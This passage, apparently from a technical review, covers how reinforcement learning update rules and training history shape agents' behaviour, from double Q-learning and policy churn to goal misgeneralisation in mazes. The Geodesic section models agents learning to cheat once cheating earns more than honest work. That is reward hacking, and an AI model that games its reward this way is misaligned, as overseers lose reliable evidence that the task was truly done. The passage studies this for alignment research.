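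Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. Each update changes one of them, chosen at random. When the agent updates Q₁, it finds the best next action according to Q₁ but takes that action's value from Q₂:

a* = argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′)

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α ( r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a) )

The two tables learn from different samples, so an action that Q₁ overvalues by chance is unlikely to be overvalued as much by Q₂. Van Hasselt tested the method on roulette, with 170 one-dollar bets, most of which lost about five cents on average, and an option to stop playing. Q-learning used a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of updates, and after 100,000 updates of every action it valued each bet at more than 20 dollars. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

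Double Q-learning can underestimate values. If two actions are worth 0 and −1 and the errors in their estimates are standard normal, the highest estimate averages 0.20, above the true maximum of 0. The double estimate averages −0.24, because Q₁ sometimes selects the worse action. TD3, a later algorithm for continuous actions such as a robot's joint movements, uses the lower of two estimates, so it tends to underestimate values more.

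Neither method addresses the hot stove effect. When an episode ends after a single choice, the update contains no next action and no maximum, so double Q-learning stops sampling B after unlucky rewards, much as Q-learning does.

### Whether pessimism or optimism prevails

Both errors can affect the same agent at different times. Suppose an agent can either take A for 0.5 or go through a door and pick one of ten copies of B. It values the door at the highest estimate behind it, as Q-learning without discounting would, and makes no random choices after trying each copy once. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one copy pays 1 on its first trial, so almost every agent overrates the door and goes through it.

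The agent then keeps picking one copy until that copy's average falls below 0.5, and moves on to another that still looks good. After 100 trials behind the door, about a third of agents have given up on all ten copies and returned to A, and after 1,000 trials about three-quarters have. With one copy instead of ten, 92% would have left within 100 trials. More options therefore prolong the optimism. The agent eventually corrects its optimistic estimates by testing them, but nothing corrects its pessimistic estimates once it has left.

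Pessimism is thus more likely when an agent gathers its own data, has few actions, explores little and averages over all its experience. Optimism lasts longer if something keeps creating new errors, such as a neural network whose estimates for one state shift when it trains on others. It also lasts longer if the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, because it can't try overrated actions and correct its estimates. An observer therefore can't infer much from knowing that a cautious agent learned by Q-learning, because the exploration schedule, the number of actions and the source of the data all affect its attitude to risk.

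### Policy churn

When value estimates are stored in a table, an update changes the estimate for one action in one state. In a neural network, it also shifts the estimates for other states, and a small shift can change which action has the highest estimate. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often this happens. Deep Q-networks use an older copy of the network, called the target network, to compute their updates. The researchers compared the highest-rated actions of the two networks when this copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the agent's stored experience.

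Schaul and colleagues measured how often a single update changes an agent's highest-rated action, using 15 Atari games with three random seeds each. The action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a deep Q-network with double Q-learning, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At a rate of 10%, the ten million updates in a typical training run would change the highest-rated action in each state about a million times. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it takes to change the highest-rated action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000.

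The policy keeps changing after performance levels off. In Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal, each update late in training still changed the policy in about 5% of states. Most of these changes cannot be improvements. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many of them move the agent between policies of equal value, such as going up then left and going left then up.

Churn affects behaviour during training because the agent acts on its changing estimates. In DoubleDQN, which updates its network every 16 frames, or nearly four times per second of play, churn produced much of the exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that the agent learned well in many games when they removed random moves after the first 2% of training. They then reduced churn by letting the agent act on the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered performance, and in most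 games the agent failed badly when they removed the random moves too.

A more recent result, from *NFQ2.0* (2025), is consistent with this. A value-based agent learned without random moves to balance a pole on a cart, and its best policy held the pole more steadily than any policy from five runs with the default settings. The experiment did not isolate churn as the cause, and the reward gave the agent additional guidance.

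A random exploratory move can pick any action, and the next move often undoes it. According to Schaul and colleagues, exploration through churn probably favours actions with nearly the highest estimates and produces more consistent behaviour over several steps. If so, churn would help an agent rediscover an action it slightly underrates but do little to make it retry one with a very low estimate, so the hot stove effect would persist for the actions with the worst early results.

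Schaul and colleagues also looked for the cause of churn. It remained high when they froze the distribution of the training data, and when they replaced Q-learning's targets with the returns the agent had received. It fell sharply when they froze the network and trained only a linear function on top of it. They conclude that churn probably requires both a deep network and noisy updates, so it does not depend on Q-learning's particular equation.

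*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) also found churn in PPO, TD3 and another algorithm that trains a policy alongside value estimates. PPO limits policy changes only on the states in the current batch, so churn can change the policy by more than the limit on other states. In algorithms that learn both a policy and its values, churn in one distorts the next update of the other. The same amount of churn affects schemes differently. In a value-based agent, a tiny change in two close estimates switches the action completely, while a policy-gradient agent's action probabilities can shift gradually.

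Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalising changes in the network's output on states outside the batch, which raised returns in most of their tests. For PPO with networks four times the usual width, the average return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, rose from 3,014 to 4,917. Churn is useful for exploration, but Schaul and colleagues found that agents need only a small part of it. An acting network that changed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so reducing excess churn can help as long as enough exploration remains.

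Later work has focused on agents that learn one task after another. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn increases as a network loses its ability to learn new tasks, and that reducing churn improved performance in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by changing the network's layers instead of the training procedure. Both papers concern performance, so they do not show whether reducing churn changes which of several equally good behaviours an agent adopts.

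Churn makes behavioural biases harder to measure, though it is not a bias, since changes that favour no particular action average out across agents. Two copies of an agent saved one update apart may score the same but prefer different actions in a tenth of all states, so a researcher who tests only one copy may mistake a momentary preference for a lasting tendency. Averaging the behaviour measure over several copies from late in each run, as well as over random seeds, would reduce this risk.

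## The view that learning decides behaviour: how policy gradients reinforce early habits

Policy-gradient agents can also acquire preferences that the reward does not require, even without any error in estimated values. The size of each update depends on how often the agent already takes an action, so an action that is common early in training can gain faster than a better one.

### The softmax gradient

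A policy-gradient agent with a small set of actions usually stores a score θₐ for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b)

The sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the task has a single state and action a always gives the reward r(a), so the average reward is r̄ = Σ p(b) r(b). A small increase in θₐ raises p(a) at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)) and lowers every other p(b) at the rate p(a)p(b). Weighting these changes by the rewards gives the slope of the average reward:

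∂r̄/∂θₐ = p(a) r(a) − p(a) Σ p(b) r(b) = p(a) ( r(a) − r̄ )

The agent changes each score by this amount times the learning rate. An action that is better than average gains, but only in proportion to its current probability. Here is one update for three actions, with an average reward of 0.77 and a learning rate of 1:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
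| Best | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.0115 |
| Second-best | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.0270 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.05 | −0.77 | −0.0385 |

The best action's reward exceeds the average by nearly eight times as much as the second-best action's does. But the agent takes the best action only one-eighteenth as often, so its score rises less than half as fast, and its probability drops at first, to about 0.046. The second-best action gains only while the average reward is below 0.8, and the worst action holds the average down. As the agent stops choosing the worst action, the best one starts to catch up with the second-best, and the two are equally likely after roughly 120 updates. If all three actions had started with equal probabilities, the best would have been the most likely from the first update.

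A Q-learning agent, by contrast, changes its behaviour completely once its value estimates are in the right order, however long it followed the old habit. Suppose it estimates each action's value as the average of past rewards, and it has picked the second-best action thousands of times. The first time it tries the best action, it estimates that action's value at 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the other, and switches at once. If 10% of its choices are random, it takes about 30 rounds on average to make that first try. An agent with a constant learning rate also needs more tries. At a rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0 passes 0.8 only after 16 of them.

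### Exact and sampled updates

With the exact gradient, softmax policy gradient always converges to the best action eventually. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall in reward after t updates is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training, so learning can be very slow when c is small. In the paper's example, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst action starts with a probability of 0.94. When the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the agent is close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two starting probabilities are swapped, the agent takes more than 7,000 updates just to move away from the second-best action. For tasks with many states, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning,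 Games and Control* (2023) describes cases that take exponential time or worse.

Real agents don't have the exact gradient. They try an action and update on the reward they get. If the agent takes action a and receives r, REINFORCE changes the scores as follows, with learning rate η:

θₐ ← θₐ + η (1 − p(a)) r

θ_b ← θ_b − η p(b) r for every other action b

This equals the exact gradient when averaged over the agent's choices. But a single update raises the score of whatever action the agent took, as long as the reward was positive. An early run of mediocre choices therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat them.

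Agents trained with the plain update above don't get stuck for good. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that the update reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. This happens because the factor 1 − p(a) shrinks the updates as the agent becomes more certain. Even if the agent took the same action every time, the chance of a different choice would fall no faster than 1/t. Those chances add up to infinity, so the agent is sure to try something else eventually. A related paper, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), extends the convergence result to policies that compute their scores from features of the actions, under some conditions on the features.

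The natural policy gradient, a faster method, lacks this safeguard. It rescales each update to allow for how strongly each score affects the probabilities. In a one-state task, this raises the chosen action's score by ηr/p(a). The step stays large even when p(a) is close to 1, so the chance of a different choice falls exponentially. The sum of these chances over all future steps is therefore finite, so the agent may never try another action.

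Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this with a "committal rate", which is how fast the total probability of all other actions would fall if the agent took one action forever. If that probability falls like 1/t^α, the rate is α. They proved that an algorithm with a rate above 1 for any inferior action has a positive chance of never reaching the best one. The plain gradient has a rate of exactly 1, while the natural gradient has an infinite rate. The natural gradient does much better than the plain one when gradients are exact, so the flaw comes from combining large steps with the agent's own choice of samples.

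Mei, Dai and colleagues also use this to explain why PPO's results vary so much with the random seed, since PPO descends from the natural policy gradient. The explanation is plausible but goes beyond their theorems, which assume rewards without noise and do not analyse PPO's limit on policy changes. They recommend training several agents and keeping the best. This works when the agents differ in reward, but reward can't distinguish two agents that have settled on different, equally good actions.

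A guarantee about the end of training is also little help in predicting how agents that stop earlier will behave. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a task with two nearly equal best actions and many that are much worse. While the agent is learning to avoid the bad actions, the scores of the two good ones both rise, but unevenly. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of the two has nearly all the probability by the time the agent has learned to avoid the bad actions, and which one it is depends on chance. With enough bad actions, preventing this requires a learning rate of about the square of the gap between the two best actions, or roughly 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01.

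Lattimore proves this for a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), gives a guarantee for ordinary discrete updates that also needs a very small learning rate, a requirement he calls disappointing. The failure is serious for total reward because the loss never stops accumulating. But an agent that settled on the wrong action scores only 0.01 less per round than one that settled on the right one, so the two look almost the same on a test of reward even though they always choose different actions.

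### Baselines

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before each update, usually to make individual updates less noisy. If the baseline doesn't depend on the chosen action, subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

The baseline also changes which choices the agent reinforces. If the agent choosing among the three actions in the table makes its usual choice, the second-best action, that action's score rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 with no baseline. The score rises by 0.003 with a baseline equal to the average reward, and falls by 0.01 with a baseline of 0.9. The average change in that score is 0.027 in all three cases, because updates from the agent's rare choices make up the difference. An agent with a low baseline reinforces almost any action it takes, while one with a high baseline moves away from its habits until it finds a better action.

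Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested whether the choice of baseline matters apart from its effect on noise. They took the baseline that minimises noise and shifted it up or down by 0.5, which adds the same amount of noise either way. The task had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best action started with a probability of only about 0.6%. They ran the natural policy gradient 15 times with each baseline. Some agents settled on the second-best action with the lower baseline, while every agent reached the best action with the higher one. Some agents also failed to reach it with the least noisy baseline, but none failed when the baseline was the average reward.

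Even in a simpler task, an agent can settle on an action that earns no reward. One action gives 1, the other gives 0, and the baseline is −1, so even a reward of 0 makes the chosen action more likely. Chung and colleagues ran 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. From the lowest rate to the highest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the agents converged to the zero-reward action. An agent that starts with equal odds of choosing either action and has a learning rate of 0.5 has a calculated chance of about 24% of taking the zero-reward action at every step.

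*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that using the average reward as the baseline lets the natural policy gradient reach the best action. The paper attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than lower noise, which remains unbounded with or without the baseline. As an agent settles on one action, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so repeating it brings almost no further reinforcement. PPO normally subtracts an estimate of this average, which is another reason to doubt that it inherits the worst behaviour of the natural gradient.

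The effect also appears in tasks with many states. Chung and colleagues built a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, placing the best goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents with low baselines became nearly deterministic sooner and often ended up with a worse policy. At the lowest baseline, they got stuck without reaching any goal in time. Agents with high baselines earned more but kept varying their actions and never quite reached the optimum. The baseline, which many papers would treat as a technical detail, can therefore affect how fixed an agent's behaviour becomes.

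Another remedy is random exploration, in which a separate policy picks the actions and gives each one enough probability, and the update corrects for the difference between the two policies. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline. So part of the contrast with Q-learning comes from how each method usually gathers data. Q-learning agents typically make some random moves whatever their estimates are, while policy-gradient agents explore only as much as their current policy does.

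### Equal rewards

So far the actions have differed in reward, if only slightly. If two actions tie for the highest reward, Mei, Xiao and colleagues' result guarantees only that their combined probability approaches 1. How that probability is split between them depends on the course of training.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Geodesic, a research group that works on AI alignment, analysed this case in a toy model. If actions 1 and 2 share the highest reward R, their scores draw apart at the rate

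p(1)(R − r̄) − p(2)(R − r̄) = (p(1) − p(2)) (R − r̄)

Whichever action starts ahead therefore keeps increasing its lead as long as the agent sometimes takes a worse action. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer". For example, suppose two successful actions each give a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and the agent starts with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. By the time the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the split between the two successful actions has gone from 60:40 to about 92:8. This holds for any small learning rate, because a lower rate slows the rise in success and the shift in the split equally.

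An agent that starts with an exactly even split keeps it under the exact gradient. Geodesic simulated sampled updates using the leave-one-out method (RLOO), in which the agent tries several actions each round and the baseline for each action is the average reward of the others. Agents that started out even ended up with different preferences, depending on what they happened to try first. These preferences varied less with a lower learning rate and more samples per round, which bring the updates closer to the exact gradient.

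Comparing average behaviour would miss these preferences because they cancel out across agents. The averages do differ when the starting policy is uneven. That policy then sets the direction of the preference, and the update rule determines how much training magnifies it.

Geodesic also considers a case where an honest attempt at a task earns a reward of 0.8, because it succeeds 80% of the time, and cheating earns 1.0, because it always works. The first example above used the same rewards, with cheating as the best action. If cheating starts out rare enough, the agent learns to be honest first and turns to cheating only if training continues long enough. With sampled updates, some agents with the same starting point begin cheating early, so making cheating rare at the start lowers the risk but does not remove it.

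In a further variant, the agent chooses between two ways of thinking that lead to the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. Both earn the same reward in training, so the one that starts out more likely comes to dominate. Agents with different starting points had identical training curves but behaved differently in new situations. According to the post, none of this proves that language models behave the same way. The setup has three actions, one task and a softmax policy, whereas in a large model the scores share parameters, so strengthening one behaviour also changes others.

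### Policy entropy on personalisation tasks

Shared parameters are central to the experiments of Dereventsov and colleagues, whose digit-naming agents appeared earlier. They compared a deep Q-network with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which subtracts an estimated average return from each reward. The agents had five tasks:

- naming the digit in an image, or the object in a small colour photograph, with ten possible answers each;
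- recommending one of 50 songs from a Spotify playlist to simulated listeners with different favourite genres;
- choosing which of 50 products to advertise to a simulated shopper;
- choosing one of 100 recommendations for a simulated user whose behaviour it is meant to change.

Every task is a single choice, after which the agent sees a new image or user.

They used a version of policy entropy to measure how widely each agent spread its choices. Ordinary entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), is zero for an agent that always gives the same answer to a given image, even if it uses all ten answers across the test set. They therefore averaged the policy over all the test cases before computing the entropy. An agent that uses ten answers equally often scores 2.30 on this measure, and one that uses only seven equally often scores 1.95. The maximum is 3.91 for 50 actions and 4.61 for 100.

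The policy-gradient agents tended to have low entropy during training, while the deep Q-network generally kept its entropy high. Dereventsov and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

Their explanation starts from the original pair of digit-naming agents. When the policy-gradient agent correctly answers "1", the update raises the score for "1" and lowers the score for every other digit. A wrong answer earns no reward, so it changes nothing. Pixel values are never negative, so a change learned on one image shifts the scores for all other images in the same direction. Naming a few digits correctly therefore makes the agent less likely to name the others, even when it sees one of them. The Q-learning agent updates only its estimate for the answer it gave, and lowers that estimate after a mistake. If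 it answers "1" too often, its errors soon reduce the estimate for "1".

This explains the simple agents well, but the larger experiment less well. In the larger experiment, a wrong label on the image tasks loses the agent 1/9 of a point, and PPO and A2C subtract a baseline, so these agents do learn from mistakes. Dereventsov and colleagues show that the two agents' update formulas still contain the action probabilities, while the deep Q-network's does not. The same mechanism could therefore be at work, but this doesn't show how much of the difference it causes. The learning rates also differed. On the photographs, the Q-network's rate was a twentieth of the others', so it may have had less time to narrow its choices. The rates were equal on the three recommendation tasks, so those results are better evidence.

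Low entropy also means different things in different tasks. The ten digits are about equally common, so an agent that never outputs "7" is making errors. But a few songs may suit most listeners, and then a good agent would recommend them often. The curves also compare agents after the same number of interactions rather than at the same return.

### Entropy bonuses

Dereventsov and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedy, an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices across actions. The bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a constant τ, to the training objective. In a one-state task, this is the same as replacing each reward r(a) with r(a) − τ log p(a), which adds more to the rewards of actions the agent rarely chooses.

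In the three-action example, a τ of 0.1 changes the first update to 0.0245 for the best action, 0.0010 for the second-best and −0.0255 for the worst. The best action now gains about 25 times as fast as the second-best, whereas before it gained less than half as fast as the second-best.

The bonus also changes where training ends. Mei, Xiao and colleagues show that the optimal policy becomes

p(a) ∝ exp( r(a) / τ )

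In the example, a τ of 0.1 gives the best action a final probability of 0.88, and a τ of 0.5 gives it only 0.55. With the bonus, the exact gradient approaches its final policy exponentially fast, much faster than it approaches the best action without the bonus. To get the benefit without permanently losing reward, Mei, Xiao and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and then switching it off. By then the best action is the most probable, so the slow start no longer occurs. They also tried reducing τ gradually, but proved only partial results.

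An entropy bonus has a more fundamental effect on equally good actions, because it makes an even split between them the only optimal one. Without the bonus, any split is optimal, and early habits decide which one the agent ends up with. On Jensen's grid, with the higher start and 55 equally short routes, a small bonus without discounting would lead to a policy that takes all 55 equally often and enters about 3 of the squares above the cliff on average. Anyone who predicts that a policy-gradient agent will have fixed habits therefore needs to know whether its training included an entropy bonus and whether the designer later removed it. A bonus that ends early can leave the agent with an even split, but the training objective then no longer favours that split, and sampling noise can start to make it uneven.

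### Whether policy gradients do without values

In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Lior Fox and Yonatan Loewenstein object to drawing too sharp a line between policy-gradient and value-based methods. They point out that a policy-gradient agent doesn't need values to act but does need them to learn. The return in REINFORCE's update is a one-sample estimate of the action's value, which the agent uses once and discards. Q-learning instead keeps its values and works out its policy afresh each time it acts. On this account, both methods alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. Both generally aim at the same optimal policy, and in some cases part of one method's learning process corresponds to part of the other's.

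The early-habit effect depends on what the methods store, although the objection is right about what they compute. A Q-learning agent that discovers a better action can drop its old policy immediately because it stores only values, whereas a policy-gradient agent has to undo its old scores update by update. The distinction is less clear for methods such as A2C and PPO, which store both a policy and value estimates, so errors in the estimates can affect the habits. With an entropy bonus, the distinction disappears at the optimum, where the policy's probabilities follow directly from the values.

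Fox and Loewenstein also warn against generalising from bandit problems, where an action's value is the same as its immediate reward. Most of the proofs about early commitment concern bandits. In tasks with many states, the exact gradient also weights each state by the share of time the agent spends there. An agent that has settled on one route therefore learns slowly about the others, because it rarely takes the first step towards them and rarely visits the states beyond. This suggests that early habits matter more in longer tasks, although the only direct test of that here is the four-room grid, which used exact values instead of sampled returns.

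## The view that features and training history decide behaviour

Geodesic's toy agents had identical training curves but behaved differently in new situations because they started from different policies. The third view of leftover behaviour is that this is normal. A network enters each stage of training with features it already represents easily and habits it has already formed, and reward strengthens whichever of these happen to lead to it. On this view, anyone predicting an agent's behaviour should first ask what its network learns easily and what it learned before, and only then which update rule trained it.

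### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued for this view for policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, more likely to recur. The presses can't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot has had none, so Turner sees no reason why it should come to want button presses.

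Training selects for agents that collect reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, an agent that heads for red things scores as well as one that heads for the goal. The convergence theorems for value-based methods don't settle the question, because they assume that the agent tries every action. A person who never tries a drug never learns how rewarding it is, and no sensible designer would let a real-world robot try every action.

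Turner still expects the training setup to have a substantial effect on which values an agent acquires, and he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. On his account, reward reshapes the agent's existing computations and does not specify a goal, and this should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's post. He argued that gradient descent usually finds policies that earn a lot of reward. An agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because real reward functions never match task completion perfectly. He concluded that training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time, even if exploration is incomplete.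 Turner replied that Christiano's description of gradient descent fits the plain policy gradient but not the deep Q-network. According to a later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern also considered reward the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Christiano's objection concerns agents that can reason about their own reward, so it has little bearing on a small network that sees only a maze. Such networks can still test the other half of Turner's argument, that training strengthens whatever goes along with reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had always found a coin at the far end of each level of a platform game, and it kept running to the end after they moved the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent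 in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

### Mazes with a single goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one can predict such outcomes from an agent's training history. They trained agents with PPO in 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. The agent sees a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals.

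In the simplest mazes, the goal is the only object, so an agent that has to find a red cross could learn to go to red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object. All four policies would earn the same return.

Brown and Young first trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different goal. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the red or black goals. They left out blue because the network receives red and blue in the same way, each as one colour channel. The 12 original agents and 96 retrained copies make up the 108 agents of the main analysis. Another 190 agents, for a total of 298, trained with a distractor in the maze, a second object that has no effect on reward.

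For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### From choices to Elo scores

Nothing in the training reward requires these choices to be consistent. An agent might go to red crosses over blue rings, to blue rings over green circles, and then to green circles over red crosses. Brown and Young checked for consistency with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players. Every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference:

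P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400) )

An option with a lead of 100 points has a 64% chance of being chosen, and one with a lead of 400 points has a 91% chance. The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If an agent chooses crosses over rings three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and rings over diamonds two times out of three (2 to 1), then under the formula it must choose crosses over diamonds at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

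Brown and Young also count episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They treat "no object" as another competitor and turn each result into three pairwise comparisons. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. Then A beats B in 75% of the episodes that ended at one of them, A also beats "no object" in 75%, and B ties with "no object". Brown and Young then shift all the scores so that "no object" has a score of zero. The agent usually ignores an object with a negative score.

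To test the scores, Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three groups and predicted the fourth. The agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This excludes pairs in which the two objects' choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted choice rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

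So 24 numbers summarise most of what an agent does in 276 situations it never met in training. This is good evidence that the agents' leftover behaviour follows a ranking, but it is not evidence that they represent goals internally or plan towards them. A network that only moves towards whichever patch of the image activates it most would also produce a consistent ranking.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

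To see which features matter, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with a given feature, such as everything red. Shape generally guided the agents more than colour did, which agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects by a wide margin. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which mainly followed colour.

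Agents kept some preferences from earlier goals. One agent, trained on a blue object and then on a red cross, learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue and for the shape of its first goal. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

The first goal also affected what the agents learned from the second. When both goals were red, for instance, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agents learned much less about the new shape than agents that had no earlier training. The order of training mattered when the goals shared a feature, and agents were often much less likely to value the cross if it was in the second goal. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

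A likely reason is that an agent that already heads for red objects will find a red cross without responding to its shape. Its reward is high from the start, so further training has little to reinforce. The learning curves fit this explanation. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

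Agents that had trained on more features went after more kinds of object, although most agents still ignored most objects.

These comparisons hold the update rule constant, so the scheme cannot explain the differences between the agents. Two agents that finished on the same goal with the same algorithm chose differently because of what they had learned earlier. But Brown and Young did not match the agents by return, and the two-stage agents had twice as much training. They also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals serve much the same purpose as repeated runs, which is reasonable for the averages but less so for individual cases.

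### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. Their four-step method, called latent policy gradients, replays training on a few hidden, or latent, numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one per colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 elsewhere.
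2. Give the agent ten latent numbers, w, and compute the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how easily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to another.
3. Convert values into choices. The probability of choosing an object is proportional to exp(v), and doing nothing has a value of 0. With a single object, the agent therefore reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)).
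4. Simulate training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that raises p + τh(p). The term h(p) is the entropy of the choice between going to the goal and doing nothing, and τ is its weight. For a second stage, start from the w that the first stage produced.

An outer loop then adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. This gives 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together.

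With one object in the maze, each step changes w by a multiple of

(1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the softmax gradient. The change is always in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends only on the goal's features, and the change stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.70, so training stops when v is about 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches its goal 81% of the time.

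Over a whole stage, training therefore adds just enough value to bring the goal up to 1/τ, and divides it among the goal's features according to how easily each gains value. Brown and Young describe this geometrically as projecting w onto the set of points where the goal has the value 1/τ.

A simplified calculation shows how the order of training comes in. The fitted rates at which features gain value are about 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and 4.5 for red. Suppose that every feature starts at zero and training on one does not spill over to the others:

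| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the agent already values red at 0.61 when it starts on red crosses. It needs only another 0.83 to reach the required 1.43, and the cross gets about two-thirds of that. The agent ends up valuing the red ring at 1.71 and the red cross at 1.43, so it would choose the ring over its most recent goal 57% of the time. With the fitted starting values and spill-over, the numbers change but the pattern is the same.

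The calculation also explains why order hardly matters when two goals share no feature. Without spill-over, training on the second goal doesn't affect any feature of the first, so the agent ends up with the same values in either order. Brown and Young note the resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning (1972). In that model, an animal that has learned that a tone signals food will learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

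The fitted rates make the rule about shape and colour more precise. The cross, plus and ring all gain value faster than any colour. The diamond's rate of 3.5 is below those of red and blue but well above black's 1.6. This fits the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond, which mainly followed the colour.

### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured a prediction's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed choices, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they agree. They compared the full model with simpler versions in two tests. In the first, they fitted each model to three-quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. In the second, they fitted each model to agents with one stage of training and predicted agents with two.

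| Model | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No spill-over between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses the last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives all outcomes equal odds | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs in the data they fitted it to. Accuracy fell to 79% when they left out the episodes that ended at neither object, so part of the model's success lies in predicting which objects an agent will ignore. They did not report this kind of accuracy for held-out histories, but the full model's error is almost the same on held-out histories (0.153) as on the fitted data (0.151), so overfitting probably contributed little.

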